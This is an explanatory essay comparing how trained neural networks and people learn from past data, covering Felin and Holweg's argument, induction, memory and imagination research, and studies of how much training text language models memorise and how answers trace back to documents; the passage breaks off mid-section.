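# Are trained neural networks limited to past data? A comparison with human learning from experience

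## The claim and the four questions inside it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it by running batches of examples through it and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to bring the output closer to what they want. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is trained mostly on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and training adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting each token from the ones before it. *Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) puts the training text of the newest models of early 2024 at about 13 trillion tokens. A person reading day and night at 9,000 words an hour would need more than 164,000 years to read it all.

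*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes the training stages that now tend to follow text prediction. Developers first train the network on solutions that people have written out step by step. Then people rank the model's own answers, a second network learns to predict those rankings, and developers use its scores to adjust the model's weights further. In mathematics and programming, a program can check whether an answer is right, so no human judge is needed. Training data in the full sense therefore include the model's own graded attempts as well as human writing.

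At some point the developers stop, fix the weights and release the model. A model in this state is frozen: everyone who uses it sends questions to the same unchanging set of numbers. The date after which nothing more entered the training data is its knowledge cutoff. In symbols, a frozen model is

y = f(w, x)

where y is the output, w the weights and x the input at the moment of use. Past data settled w. But x is whatever the model receives now: a question, a document, a search result, an error message, and also the text the model has itself produced so far in working on the problem. A model with a cutoff last winter has no trace of this morning's train times in w. Paste the timetable into the prompt and it can plan the journey. (Chatbots usually add some randomness when they pick each token. That makes no difference to the argument, since random numbers carry no news.) To say that a frozen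 model has only its training data to go on is to describe w and forget x.

### Felin and Holweg's argument

Felin and Holweg, two management scholars, give the strongest version of the claim. They argue that machine learning is "backward-looking and imitative", and that a language model's only guide to whether a statement is true is how often its training text repeats it. They imagine a model trained in 1633 on everything published up to then. If asked whether the earth goes round the sun, as Galileo said, it would give the answer of Aristotle and Ptolemy, because many centuries of earth-centred writing would far outweigh his. In their view, people can do better because they can hold a belief that the available evidence goes against and then go out and produce new evidence for it. Felin and Holweg call this gap between belief and evidence a data-belief asymmetry.

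Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than fifty pounds, and concluded that people would never fly. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896. In 1903 Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd, and the *New York Times* guessed that success was between one million and ten million years away. Anyone who based their beliefs on this evidence should have given up. The Wright brothers, who flew within weeks of Langley's failure, asked why the earlier machines had failed. They split the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, built a wind tunnel, and measured how wings of different shapes behaved in it. They also found that some of Lilienthal's lift figures were too high.

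The story shows that the Wright brothers got the decisive figures by acting, since no library had them. Whether this is a difference between people and machines is less clear. Lilienthal and Langley also believed in flight, so belief cannot be what set the Wrights apart. Felin and Holweg concede that it is hard to distinguish in advance between a deluded belief and one that is ahead of its time, and that they chose their example opportunistically. The brothers also relied on past data. They asked the Smithsonian for records of earlier attempts, went through Lilienthal's numbers and watched how birds set their wings in a turn. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School likewise argues in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a printed debate by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), that the breakthrough built on thirty years of other people's research and failure.

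The machine's half of the contrast assumes, among other things, that f returns the majority opinion of the training text. Galileo had published his observations of the phases of Venus, which Ptolemy's system cannot produce, twenty years before 1633, so the imagined training set would contain them. What training does to w determines whether a network could weigh one such observation against a thousand repetitions of the old view, but the thought experiment simply stipulates the answer. An approximate test is possible. Felin, in the debate by Chatterji and colleagues, points to language models that a team in Zurich has trained only on text from before cutoff dates ranging from 1913 to 1946. He says that such models cannot reason forward about new problems, but he gives no test results.

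The other assumption is that the model has only its training text, while the Wrights have a workshop. Felin and Sako argue in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* that AI is "necessarily always backward-looking, as its outputs are a function of inputs". The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. The function takes two inputs, the trained weights w and whatever the model is given when it runs, and only w has to be old. The other input can include a wind-tunnel reading that someone typed in a minute ago.

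An online reply of April 2024, *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, grants that a model that cannot act on its environment cannot create new knowledge about it. But it argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, and that a network can predict suitable actions much as it predicts words. This seems right, though the review describes no model that had run an experiment. As evidence that a model can take up contrarian beliefs, the review reports that the chatbot Claude, told to play a creative scientist, argued that tables might be conscious. This evidence is weaker, because a model that will defend anything on request still has to sort Galileo's astronomy from the astrology of his near-contemporary Tycho Brahe, which was the difficulty Felin and Holweg raised. They restrict their claim to AI as it stood when they wrote, and allow that future systems might reproduce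 the kind of reasoning they describe.

### The past is all anyone has

The usual reply is that people are no better off. Felipe Csaszar, another participant in the debate by Chatterji and colleagues, makes it in one sentence: "humans, too, learn only from the data of past experiences". (Some cognitive scientists go further and describe the brain itself as a device that fits past data.)

David Hume raised this difficulty in 1739. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains his reasoning with the example of bread. Every loaf with a certain appearance has nourished us so far, so we expect the next one to do the same. This inference assumes that cases we have not met will resemble those we have. Hume argued that neither logic alone nor experience can justify this assumption. Logic cannot, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change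 its course tomorrow. Experience cannot, because we would have to rely on the same assumption to conclude that it will keep holding because it has held so far. Hume accepted that we draw such inferences and that they serve us well, but he attributed them to habit. After often encountering flame together with heat, we come to expect heat when we see a flame.

The no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning, which date from the 1990s, are related to this argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. Suppose a fixed rule determines whether each kind is tasty. There are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. A learner tastes six of the eight kinds and finds none of them tasty. Only four rules fit that result, because each of the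 untasted kinds, 7 and 8, could be tasty or not. Suppose the learner now guesses that kind 7 is not tasty and kind 8 is.

| Rule still possible | Kind 7 | Kind 8 | Share of guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | not tasty | not tasty | 1/2 |
| B | not tasty | tasty | 0 |
| C | tasty | not tasty | 1 |
| D | tasty | tasty | 1/2 |

The average error is (1/2 + 0 + 1 + 1/2) / 4 = 1/2. Different guesses would change which rows contain the errors but not the average, so no learner can do better than random guessing on average over these four rules.

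The result depends on an average that gives every rule the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nothing motivates this weighting, and that it comes close to assuming that learning is impossible. If all 256 rules are equally likely, the taste of each kind is in effect a separate coin toss, and six tosses carry no information about the seventh. A more modest result survives their criticism. No procedure that works from data alone succeeds in every possible world, so every such procedure must have an inductive bias, which is a preference for some generalisations over others that fit the same examples. A learner that prefers simple rules will pick rule A after six bland bowls, and will do well wherever the world is that regular. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the same argument in general terms, claiming that if we prefer the simplest theory that fits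 the examples and assume that the environment has some structure, we can prove that inductive learning works.

The oatmeal case applies to brains as much as to networks, because the theorem covers any procedure that goes from data to conclusions. Having only the past to learn from therefore cannot be what separates them. They may differ in their inductive biases. Felin and Holweg estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, a tiny fraction of 13 trillion, yet the child learns to speak. Either the child's bias suits human language much better or its other senses help a good deal, and probably both are true. Brains and networks may also differ in their access to new data. A learner who can eat a bowl of kind 7 can eliminate two of the four rules, and the Wrights used their wind tunnel to narrow down theories of lift in the same way.

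In these terms Felin and Holweg's position becomes more plausible, because people lean towards causal explanations and can test them by physically intervening. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites research in which children as young as two worked out causes this way. It argues that a system able to model only statistical associations cannot reliably answer questions about what would happen if someone intervened. The argument applies only to systems with that limit. Finding out whether a given trained network has it requires testing the network, because the age of its training data does not settle the question.

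### Out of which distribution?

The term "out of distribution" comes up often in this dispute. A case is out of distribution when it comes from a different source, or follows a different rule, than the training examples did. In the debate by Chatterji and colleagues, Felin writes that anything genuinely novel is "out of distribution" for systems trained on historical data. Felin and Sako take the term to mean data that the AI has not encountered before, which is too broad. A new photograph of a dog from the same collection as the training photographs is in distribution, even though the network was not trained on it.

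"Out-of-distribution" describes how a case relates to a particular training set, so the phrase has no definite meaning until someone names the set. An example from Felin and Sako shows why. They describe a puzzle that uses an alphabet with *b* and *u* swapped. If "a u c d" turns into "a u c e", what does "q r s t" turn into? People readily see that the answer is "q r s b", but the language models of the time often missed it. The puzzle is out-of-distribution for a network whose training text held only the usual alphabet. If ten thousand exercises with swapped letters are added to the training data and the network is trained again, the same puzzle becomes routine. Developers seldom publish their training sets in full, so many confident statements about what is or isn't out-of-distribution for a commercial model can't be checked.

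The same goes for people. The Wrights' machine had no precedent among successful powered flights, but it was much less novel compared with birds and Lilienthal's gliders.

### Four questions

The claim that people can go beyond their data and networks cannot runs at least four questions together.

| Question | A frozen model | A person |
|---|---|---|
| Information: can it know facts its data do not settle? | Naming the winner of an election that took place after the cutoff, with nothing about it in the prompt | A sailor naming the same winner after three months at sea without a radio |
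| Generalisation: can it do tasks unlike those it trained on? | Solving the swapped-letter puzzle after training on the usual alphabet alone | Driving in Paris after learning to drive in London |
| Discovery: can it reach truths nobody had written down? | Finding a proof of an open conjecture that a proof checker accepts | The Wrights measuring the lift of a new wing |
| Retention: does it keep what it learns in use? | Avoiding, in a new conversation, a mistake that a user corrected in the last one | Getting a colleague's name right a week after hearing the correction |

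The answer to the information question is no in both columns, and showing this takes no experiment. Two worlds could have the same training data and the same prompt but different election winners. Since w and x are the same in both, f gives the same answer, or the same odds of each answer, and a definite answer that is right in one world is wrong in the other. The model may still guess well from the polls, and so may the sailor, who is in the same position.

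Felin and Holweg's argument seems stronger than it is if we confuse discovery with gaining new information about the world. They conclude that language models cannot generate new knowledge beyond random flukes, and they use the story of flight as support. The lift of an untried wing did not follow from anything the Wrights had read, so someone had to measure it. But a mathematical proof can be new without any new facts about the world, because the theorem follows from textbook axioms. The flight story therefore doesn't support their conclusion as it applies to proofs.

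The formula also shows a difference in retention. Using the model does not change its weights, w, so it loses whatever it received through the input, x, once x is gone, unless other software saves a note and puts it into a later prompt. The Wrights could remember what they had learned from their wind tunnel from one day to the next without such help. But this difference exists because developers choose to freeze the weights, and they can train a frozen model further.

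## How people draw on past experience

When the Wright brothers worked on flight, they drew on their reading and their own measurements. They also relied on eyes, hands and brains that handled moving objects well, an ability they owed largely to their ancestors. In this wide sense, a person's past experience includes what their ancestors went through long before that person was born.

### What evolution supplies

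The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that animals owe most of their abilities to their genes and comparatively little to learning. A foal can walk within hours of birth, which leaves little time to learn from examples. But genes cannot contain a finished set of weights. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold about six billion bits. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) puts the number of synapses, the adjustable connections between brain cells, at over 100 trillion, or roughly 17,000 for every bit. Genes can therefore supply rules for wiring a brain, but growth and learning have to set the individual connections.

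In *Fitting Elephants*, Mitra (2021) locates these rules in the coarse wiring plan, which determines which groups of cells connect to which others. Members of a species share this plan, but individual synapses differ between animals and change with learning. The inherited wiring is an inductive bias and contains no facts about subjects such as Paris or chess, but its influence can still be strong. Mitra notes that songbirds learn their songs from one another, yet their song culture can re-emerge from innate sources over several generations.

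Even so, people still rely on the past. Evolution selected those biases in environments that no longer exist, and they may not suit future ones. Hasson and colleagues compare an animal moved out of its habitat, which may die, to a network asked about cases far from its training examples.

An untrained network inherits much less. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, an unpublished philosophy paper, notes that today's networks start with virtually no information about their tasks. But engineers design some image networks to process every small patch of a picture in the same way, an idea they took from the visual system of mammals. Rothschild says that training a network to recognise objects would not be feasible without such a constraint.

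### Slow and fast memory

Within a lifetime, the brain seems to learn at two speeds. An influential theory, known as complementary learning systems, assigns the fast learning to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, which stores individual experiences. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, changes slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common. German, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items*, describe recordings from animals that fit this picture. Certain cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular place, so a walk produces a sequence of firing. When the animal later rests or sleeps, the sequence recurs at higher speed, in step with activity in the neocortex. This suggests that the neocortex is learning from the replay. (Mixing old examples with new ones in this way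 also protects old knowledge, which artificial networks easily lose when they train on something new.)

The fast system supports episodic memory, the memory of particular events. Remembering an event can later help with a task nobody had in mind when it happened. German and colleagues build on this idea to explain how people can immediately tell rabbits, tractors and unicorns apart. Hardly anyone has practised this task, and the features that separate these three are not the ones that separate a rabbit from a squirrel. The researchers propose that people recall or imagine a few good examples of each and quickly train a small network in their heads for the task.

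German and colleagues tested parts of the idea. Artificial networks learned well from small sets of carefully chosen examples in simulations, and so did people in three experiments. People's reaction times also matched the confidence of networks trained on a few valuable examples better than they matched the confidence of the other networks tested. These results fall well short of showing that people train networks in their heads, and German and colleagues mostly leave open how the brain would choose its examples. But if they are right, a person can learn a new task from old data, without any new experience of the task.

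A frozen model's weights are its slow store, and the prompt is the nearest thing it has to a fast one.

### Words heard and tokens read

Slow learning needs many examples, and language models take in far more words than children do. Felin and Holweg estimate that a child takes in 36.5 million words in the first five years, or 7.3 million a year. Hasson and colleagues also cite research that puts a child's intake at several million words a year. At 7.3 million a year, a thirteen-year-old has heard about 95 million words. The newest models of early 2024 were trained on 13 trillion tokens. If a token counts as three quarters of a word, that is nearly 10 trillion words, about 100,000 times as many as the thirteen-year-old has heard.

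In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly the number a child encounters by the age of thirteen, or on 10 million in a harder version. The organisers reported that the best design in the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words in tests that heavily emphasised grammar. So a network with no inborn ability for language can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

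The comparison is still unfair in both directions. BabyLM entrants could run the same text through a network many times, while a child hears most sentences once and has to find the word boundaries in a stream of sound. But the child can also see the dog that the word "dog" refers to. Hasson and colleagues point out that a person may see thousands of examples of an everyday kind of object in a year, each from thousands of angles, which would give children a great deal of visual data alongside very little text.

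### Imagination and memory

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, tested whether people draw on their past when they imagine something. They studied five people who had damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain and severe trouble remembering events, and compared them with ten healthy volunteers matched for age, education and IQ.

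Each participant heard ten short cues and described the scene they imagined in as much detail as possible. Seven cues named ordinary settings, including a beach, a museum, a pub and a castle. The other three concerned the participant's future, such as the next Christmas. Hassabis and colleagues told everyone to invent something rather than describe a memory. They then scored the richness of each description from 0 to 60, combining the number of details, the participant's own ratings and a scorer's judgement.

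| Measure (averages) | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Overall richness (0 to 60) | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| Statements about where things are | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Spatial coherence of the scene | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Own sense of being there (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The patients knew what belongs on a beach, and they felt about as present in their scenes as the controls did in theirs. But their scenes were separate images, not connected in space. Hassabis and colleagues also gave one patient pictures, sounds and smells to fit the scene, in case he lacked material to imagine it with, but his scores did not improve.

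Hassabis and colleagues concluded that remembering and imagining both need the hippocampus because it supplies the spatial setting into which the details fit. Some psychologists hold instead that imagination consists of recombining remembered episodes. But Hassabis and colleagues had chosen commonplace settings so that general knowledge would be enough, and the controls rated their imagined scenes as having little in common with any real memory (2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5). One of the five patients, P01, also supports them on this point. He had dense amnesia but imagined scenes as well as his matched controls, so someone can evidently do the task without being able to recall episodes normally.

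P01's case also complicates the claim about the hippocampus. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) reports that he had lost half the volume of each hippocampus, but that the remaining tissue still became active during brain scanning. That tissue may have been enough for him to imagine experiences.

Later studies disagree about whether hippocampal damage impairs people's ability to imagine events. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, a 2014 review, lists further groups of patients whose imagined events were fragmented and thin. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* adds an anecdote about the famous amnesic patient H.M. When someone asked him in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial". But Larry Squire and colleagues reported in 2010 that five patients with hippocampal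 damage imagined future events as well as healthy people did. Studies even disagree about H.C., a young woman with amnesia since early life. Kwan and colleagues had found that she was impaired at imagining her future, but a 2011 study, *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*, found the opposite.

Some kinds of invention seem to survive amnesia intact. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) asked patients to work out how events might have gone differently, in tasks that did not depend on personal memories. The patients were about as good as the controls at taking a sequence of events apart, adding new elements and changing the order. Recombining things one knows may therefore depend less on episodic memory than picturing oneself on a beach does. On all of these accounts, knowledge of what beaches and pubs are like still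 comes from experience.

### When relevant experience goes unused

A person can have the right memory and not use it. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in the early 1980s with a puzzle about a patient who has a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would destroy neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

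About one student in ten solves the tumour problem without help. Gick and Holyoak had other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads, so he splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive at the same time. About three in ten of these students solved the tumour problem. When the experimenters added a hint that the story might help, about three quarters did.

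"Analogical Problem Solving" (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) describes experiments in which students read a story about an army that splits up to attack a fortress from several directions, then tried to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming healthy tissue. Many solved the problem only after a hint that the story might help. The hint contained no information about tumours or rays, so these students already remembered the solution and could apply it, but had not noticed that it was relevant. The story and the problem share only a structure, and people mostly search their memories by subject. This is evidence against the claim that humans readily carry knowledge from one field to another.

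Skilled performance also depends on familiar material. William Chase and Herbert Simon, in *Perception in Chess* (1973), showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, a master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, a good amateur about eight and a beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon tested only three people, and later experiments with more players found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards. Still, most of the master's advantage in remembering chess positions came from knowing the patterns that occur in real games. A random board is out-of-distribution for this skill, even though it has the same squares and pieces.

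### Learning a puzzle in under an hour

People can also learn very quickly. In *Systematic human learning and generalization from a brief tutorial with explanatory feedback*, Nam and McClelland (2021) studied how far people can generalise from a narrow set of examples. They used a technique from Sudoku, a puzzle in which every row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Suppose a row still needs a 3. If every empty cell in the row except one shares a column or box with a 3, the row's 3 must go in the remaining cell.

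Nam and McClelland designed their puzzles so that the correct digit and one wrong digit each appeared three times in the grid, and people could not tell them apart by counting. Someone who partly understood the task would choose between these two digits and be right half the time.

Of the 1,985 people who entered the study online, Nam and McClelland turned away 1,714 who knew Sudoku or could already solve such puzzles. The remaining 271 worked through a tutorial built on one puzzle, which avoided stating any general rule. They then attempted 25 practice puzzles, with an explanation after each mistake. For each person, these puzzles all used the same row (or the same column), the same goal cell within it, and a correct digit from the same set of four. Any or all of these features could change in the 64 test puzzles that followed, so someone who had practised on a row might face a column with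 different digits. During the test, participants were told only whether each answer was right.

By the end of practice, 88 people met the criterion for having mastered the technique. Half of them were consistently accurate from the third practice puzzle on, and nine in ten from the tenth. They went on to solve most of the test puzzles, with some loss of accuracy on certain changes. Most of the others kept choosing between the two tempting digits. (A few of them caught on during the test.)

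A third of the participants learned a general method from a handful of examples. This proportion is a poor guide to how many people in general would do so, because the screening had removed everyone who knew Sudoku and may well have removed many who enjoy logic puzzles. Participants with more education, particularly more high-school mathematics, were more likely to succeed. Most of the successful participants could describe a valid strategy in words, and those who could did better on the changed puzzles than those whose descriptions were vague.

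Nam and McClelland suggest that learning from explanations connects these results. Someone who understands why the 3 has to go in that cell can see that the reason also applies to a column. The evidence is correlational, so mathematics lessons may have taught people to reason this way, or people who reason this way may have taken more mathematics. In either case, people learned quickly partly because they came prepared. A column with new digits is out-of-distribution relative to the 26 tutorial and practice puzzles, but the idea that rows and columns work alike is already familiar from timetables, spreadsheets and algebra.

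Neural networks can also take such a step. Abdool, Nam and McClelland (2023) report in *Continual Learning and Out of Distribution Generalization in a Systematic Reasoning Task* that networks reached high and reliable accuracy on out-of-distribution cases of a related task after the researchers added a combination of extensions to the standard set-up.

### Do brains fit data as networks do?

The chess master learns the way Hasson and colleagues would expect. They hold that brains and artificial networks belong to one family. Both adjust a vast number of connections until their behaviour fits the examples, without having to work out the rules that produced those examples. They call this direct fit. Such a learner handles a new case by its closeness to old ones, so it predicts well between known examples (interpolation) and poorly beyond their range (extrapolation).

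Hasson and colleagues trained a small artificial network on 10,000 points from a wave-shaped curve, all lying between −5 and 5 on the horizontal axis. The network predicted new points between those limits about as well as the true formula, but its predictions outside them were badly wrong. The researchers then made up a curve that follows the wave in the middle and wanders at random on either side, and trained the same network on points from −15 to 15. This time it did well over the whole range, including the parts where the wave formula would have failed. They think the real world is more like the second curve, so a learner that samples it widely and densely enough seldom has to extrapolate.

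Hasson and colleagues' main human example is face recognition. The commercial network FaceNet learned from 200 million pictures of 8 million people and can tell strangers apart almost perfectly. A person knows roughly 5,000 faces, is very good with those, and does less well with faces from a population they have rarely met. Hasson and colleagues expect a network trained only on Western faces to have the same weakness, and one trained on 5,000 people to perform more like a human. If so, much of the difference between people and machines at this task comes from the examples they have learned from.

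Hasson and colleagues do not claim that direct fit explains all of the mind. They write that human thinking, at its best, looks for global rules and uses them to extrapolate to new kinds of situations, and that how this grows out of direct fit is an open question. The successful Sudoku learners do not fit the thesis well. The twenty-six puzzles all use one row, so they are far from a dense sample of the puzzles in the test, and the people who could state the rule did best.

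Mitra takes the opposite view of the likeness between brains and networks. He agrees that large networks succeed by interpolating between enormous numbers of examples, and concludes that they must therefore be quite different from brains, which often need far fewer. He supports the first half of this with a simple interpolation method that predicts each new case from a weighted average of its nearest neighbours. For reasonably smooth problems, the number of examples n that it needs to bring the avoidable error down to ε is about

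n ≈ (1/ε)^(1 + d/2)

where d is the number of independent ways in which the examples can vary. For ε = 0.1 and d = 10, n is 10⁶, or a million examples. For d = 20 it is 10¹¹, a hundred billion. Developers can collect a million labelled pictures, and large networks may get by because real pictures vary in fewer ways than their pixel counts suggest. A learner with no such supply of examples needs a strong inductive bias, and Mitra thinks that brains get theirs from the wiring plan in the genes.

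The two papers agree on more than this suggests, since Hasson and colleagues also say that no brain starts as a blank slate. They differ over how much data people get. Mitra has the stronger argument for language, given the factor of 100,000, although the BabyLM results show that this factor overstates how much data is needed to learn grammar. The case is much less clear for vision, because a child's eyes are open all day. Mitra points out that people need to play a video game far fewer times than a network does to reach a similar score, but that count excludes the decades an adult new to the game has spent watching things fall, roll and collide.

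Children also choose some of their data. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) showed eleven-month-old babies a toy car that seemed either to pass through a solid wall or to roll off a shelf without falling. They report that babies who had seen the first trick tended to bang the car on something when they got to play with it, while those who had seen the second tended to drop it. Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz (2011) gave preschool children a toy that lit up when certain beads touched it. When the children had reason to think that only some beads worked, they were more likely to pull a joined pair apart and try each bead alone.

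A well-chosen test, like the seventh bowl of oatmeal, can teach a child as much as a great many random examples, so a child's data are more useful than their quantity suggests. This helps explain how children manage with so little text. A learner that fits its examples can also seek out better ones, so this doesn't refute direct fit. Hasson and colleagues expect that giving networks bodies to sample the world with would narrow the gap between them and children.

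Rothschild claims a more modest similarity between human and machine learning than Hasson and colleagues do. Associationism is the old view that minds learn by gradually strengthening and weakening associations in response to experience, as Pavlov's dogs learned to associate the bell with food. Critics long held that this kind of learning was too weak to produce structured thought. Rothschild replies that this objection no longer holds, because language models, image generators and game-playing programs all learn by small, repeated corrections of error. He extends this conclusion to people only if AI systems turn out to be good models of human learning.

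There is some evidence that brains learn from past experience in ways similar to neural networks. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, objects that nature does not give animals labelled examples ("Squirrels don't go to school"). Rothschild answers that a brain can make its own labels by predicting what comes next and comparing the prediction with what happens. Dopamine signals in mammals' brains track the difference between expected and actual reward, which closely parallels a standard method for training game-playing networks.

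He also points out limits to the similarity. The learning rule works only inside carefully designed structures, which the old associationists never imagined. General-purpose networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of moving bodies without purpose-built help. Using one learning rule for every subject is also compatible with inborn biases for number, space or other people's intentions, for which developmental psychologists have independent evidence. His last point is that both people and networks can be trained by slow correction of errors and still reason quickly and flexibly about a problem in front of them.

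## What the weights keep of the training data

A trained network can retain only as much of its training text as fits in its weights. Developers have trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 tokens for each weight, so most of that text cannot still be there. This limits the model's information, because a fact the weights have lost is as unavailable to it as an event after the training cutoff. It also matters for generalisation, because if the weights cannot have stored an answer, the model must have produced it some other way.

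### How much fits

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model can store. It counts a string as memorised to the extent that the string can be written down in fewer bits with the model than without it. If a model gives the next token probability p, recording that token takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for p = 1/2 and about 10 bits for p = 1/1,000.

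A model can also predict a string well without having stored it. For example, a model that can calculate will give high probabilities to the correct digits of 2¹⁰⁰ even if it has never seen them. To rule this out, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits each, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits that a model could only memorise.

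The models memorised small sets of strings completely. With larger sets, the total amount memorised levelled off at a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of weights. A model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. The ceiling averaged 3.5 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.8 with 32-bit weights, which Morris and colleagues summarise as about 3.6.

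At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights holds 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its 15 trillion tokens of training text, at four bytes per token, come to 60 terabytes, over 16,000 times as much. Morris and colleagues put the same text at about 7 terabytes, which is still nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. Good general-purpose compression programs shrink English text only about fourfold, so a model this size can't be a compressed copy of its training data.

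The exact figure is less certain than this conclusion. The largest model trained on random strings had about 20 million weights, 400 times fewer than 8 billion. Training may also fail to find the best possible weights, so the measured capacity is a lower bound. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test with random labels and found 0.78 bits per weight. Earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, using invented facts, found about 2 bits per weight. By these estimates, an 8-billion-weight model would hold between 0.8 and 2 gigabytes.

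The estimate also does not show what a model stores. A model could keep a famous speech word for word and nothing from a million forum posts.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text from which they had removed duplicates. Once a training set exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about individual passages and became better at predicting text it had never seen. They suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to keep what the passages share. They also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the models continued it exactly. Models trained on very small sets always did so for passages in their training set. Models trained on large sets did so about as often for passages they had never seen as for those in the training set, so their successes came from the text being predictable. Popular passages appear many times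 on the ordinary web, and these experiments provide little evidence about how models treat such repeated text.

### Tracing answers back to documents

To find out which documents lie behind a particular answer, one could remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changed. This would take a full training run for every document, so researchers estimate the effect with what is called an influence function:

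influence of document d on answer q ≈ g_q · H⁻¹ · g_d

Here g_d is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights, and g_q is the direction that would make the answer more likely. If the two point in roughly the same direction, the document helped to produce the answer. H describes how sharply the training error curves in each direction. Researchers have to approximate H for a model with billions of weights.

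In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line through two points. For each question, they ranked 5 million training documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer.

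| Questions whose answer was in the top 500 documents | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

The sample did contain answers to steps of the calculation for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents outside the top 500. The influential documents tended to show a method. For the slope questions, they included code that subtracts one pair of coordinates from another and divides the results. Documents that explained how to find a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that was influential for one slope question was usually influential for the others too, even though the numbers differed. Ruis and colleagues found no such overlap among most of the factual questions.

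Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from documents and applied them to new numbers. But the 5 million documents they searched, about 2.5 billion tokens, were only a sample of the training text, so the models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. They think this unlikely for sums this easy, and point out that the documents they found were clearly relevant. They also left out the data from the later training stage, in which the models learned to follow instructions.

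More recent work raises doubts about the tracing method. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a 4-billion-weight model on made-up facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. Some facts were about invented functions that always return the same value. Others were rules for sending objects to different queues, for example by whether a vehicle had stalled. The researchers then measured what share of the right documents each method ranked at the top.

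For the functions, the method Ruis and colleagues had used found 70% of the right documents when each fact came from one document and 45% when it came from fifty. For the queue rules, no method in this family found more than 32%. An ordinary keyword search did well on both tasks because the invented names and attributes were distinctive.

Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution. The standard calculation also multiplies each token's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token the model has learned to predict with 99% confidence therefore counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would, even if it states the fact. When Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, the share of correct documents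 found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

This weakens part of the case made by Ruis and colleagues. A method that misses documents teaching a rule could also miss documents containing worked answers, so the absence of such answers from the top 500 is weaker evidence than it seemed. The percentages may not carry over, though, because Yu and colleagues taught their facts to a model that was already trained. The documents on slopes are stronger evidence, because random errors in the method would be unlikely to put explanations of slopes near the top for question after question.

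### How new is the text?

A model can restate a document in new words, which a search for matching phrases would miss. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore compared texts by meaning. They used SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models whose training text is public. A separate network converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar lists. For each piece of generated text, they found the most similar training passage and divided that similarity by the typical figure for human writing from outside the training data. A score of 1 means the model's text is as close to the training data as that human writing typically is, and a higher score means it is closer.

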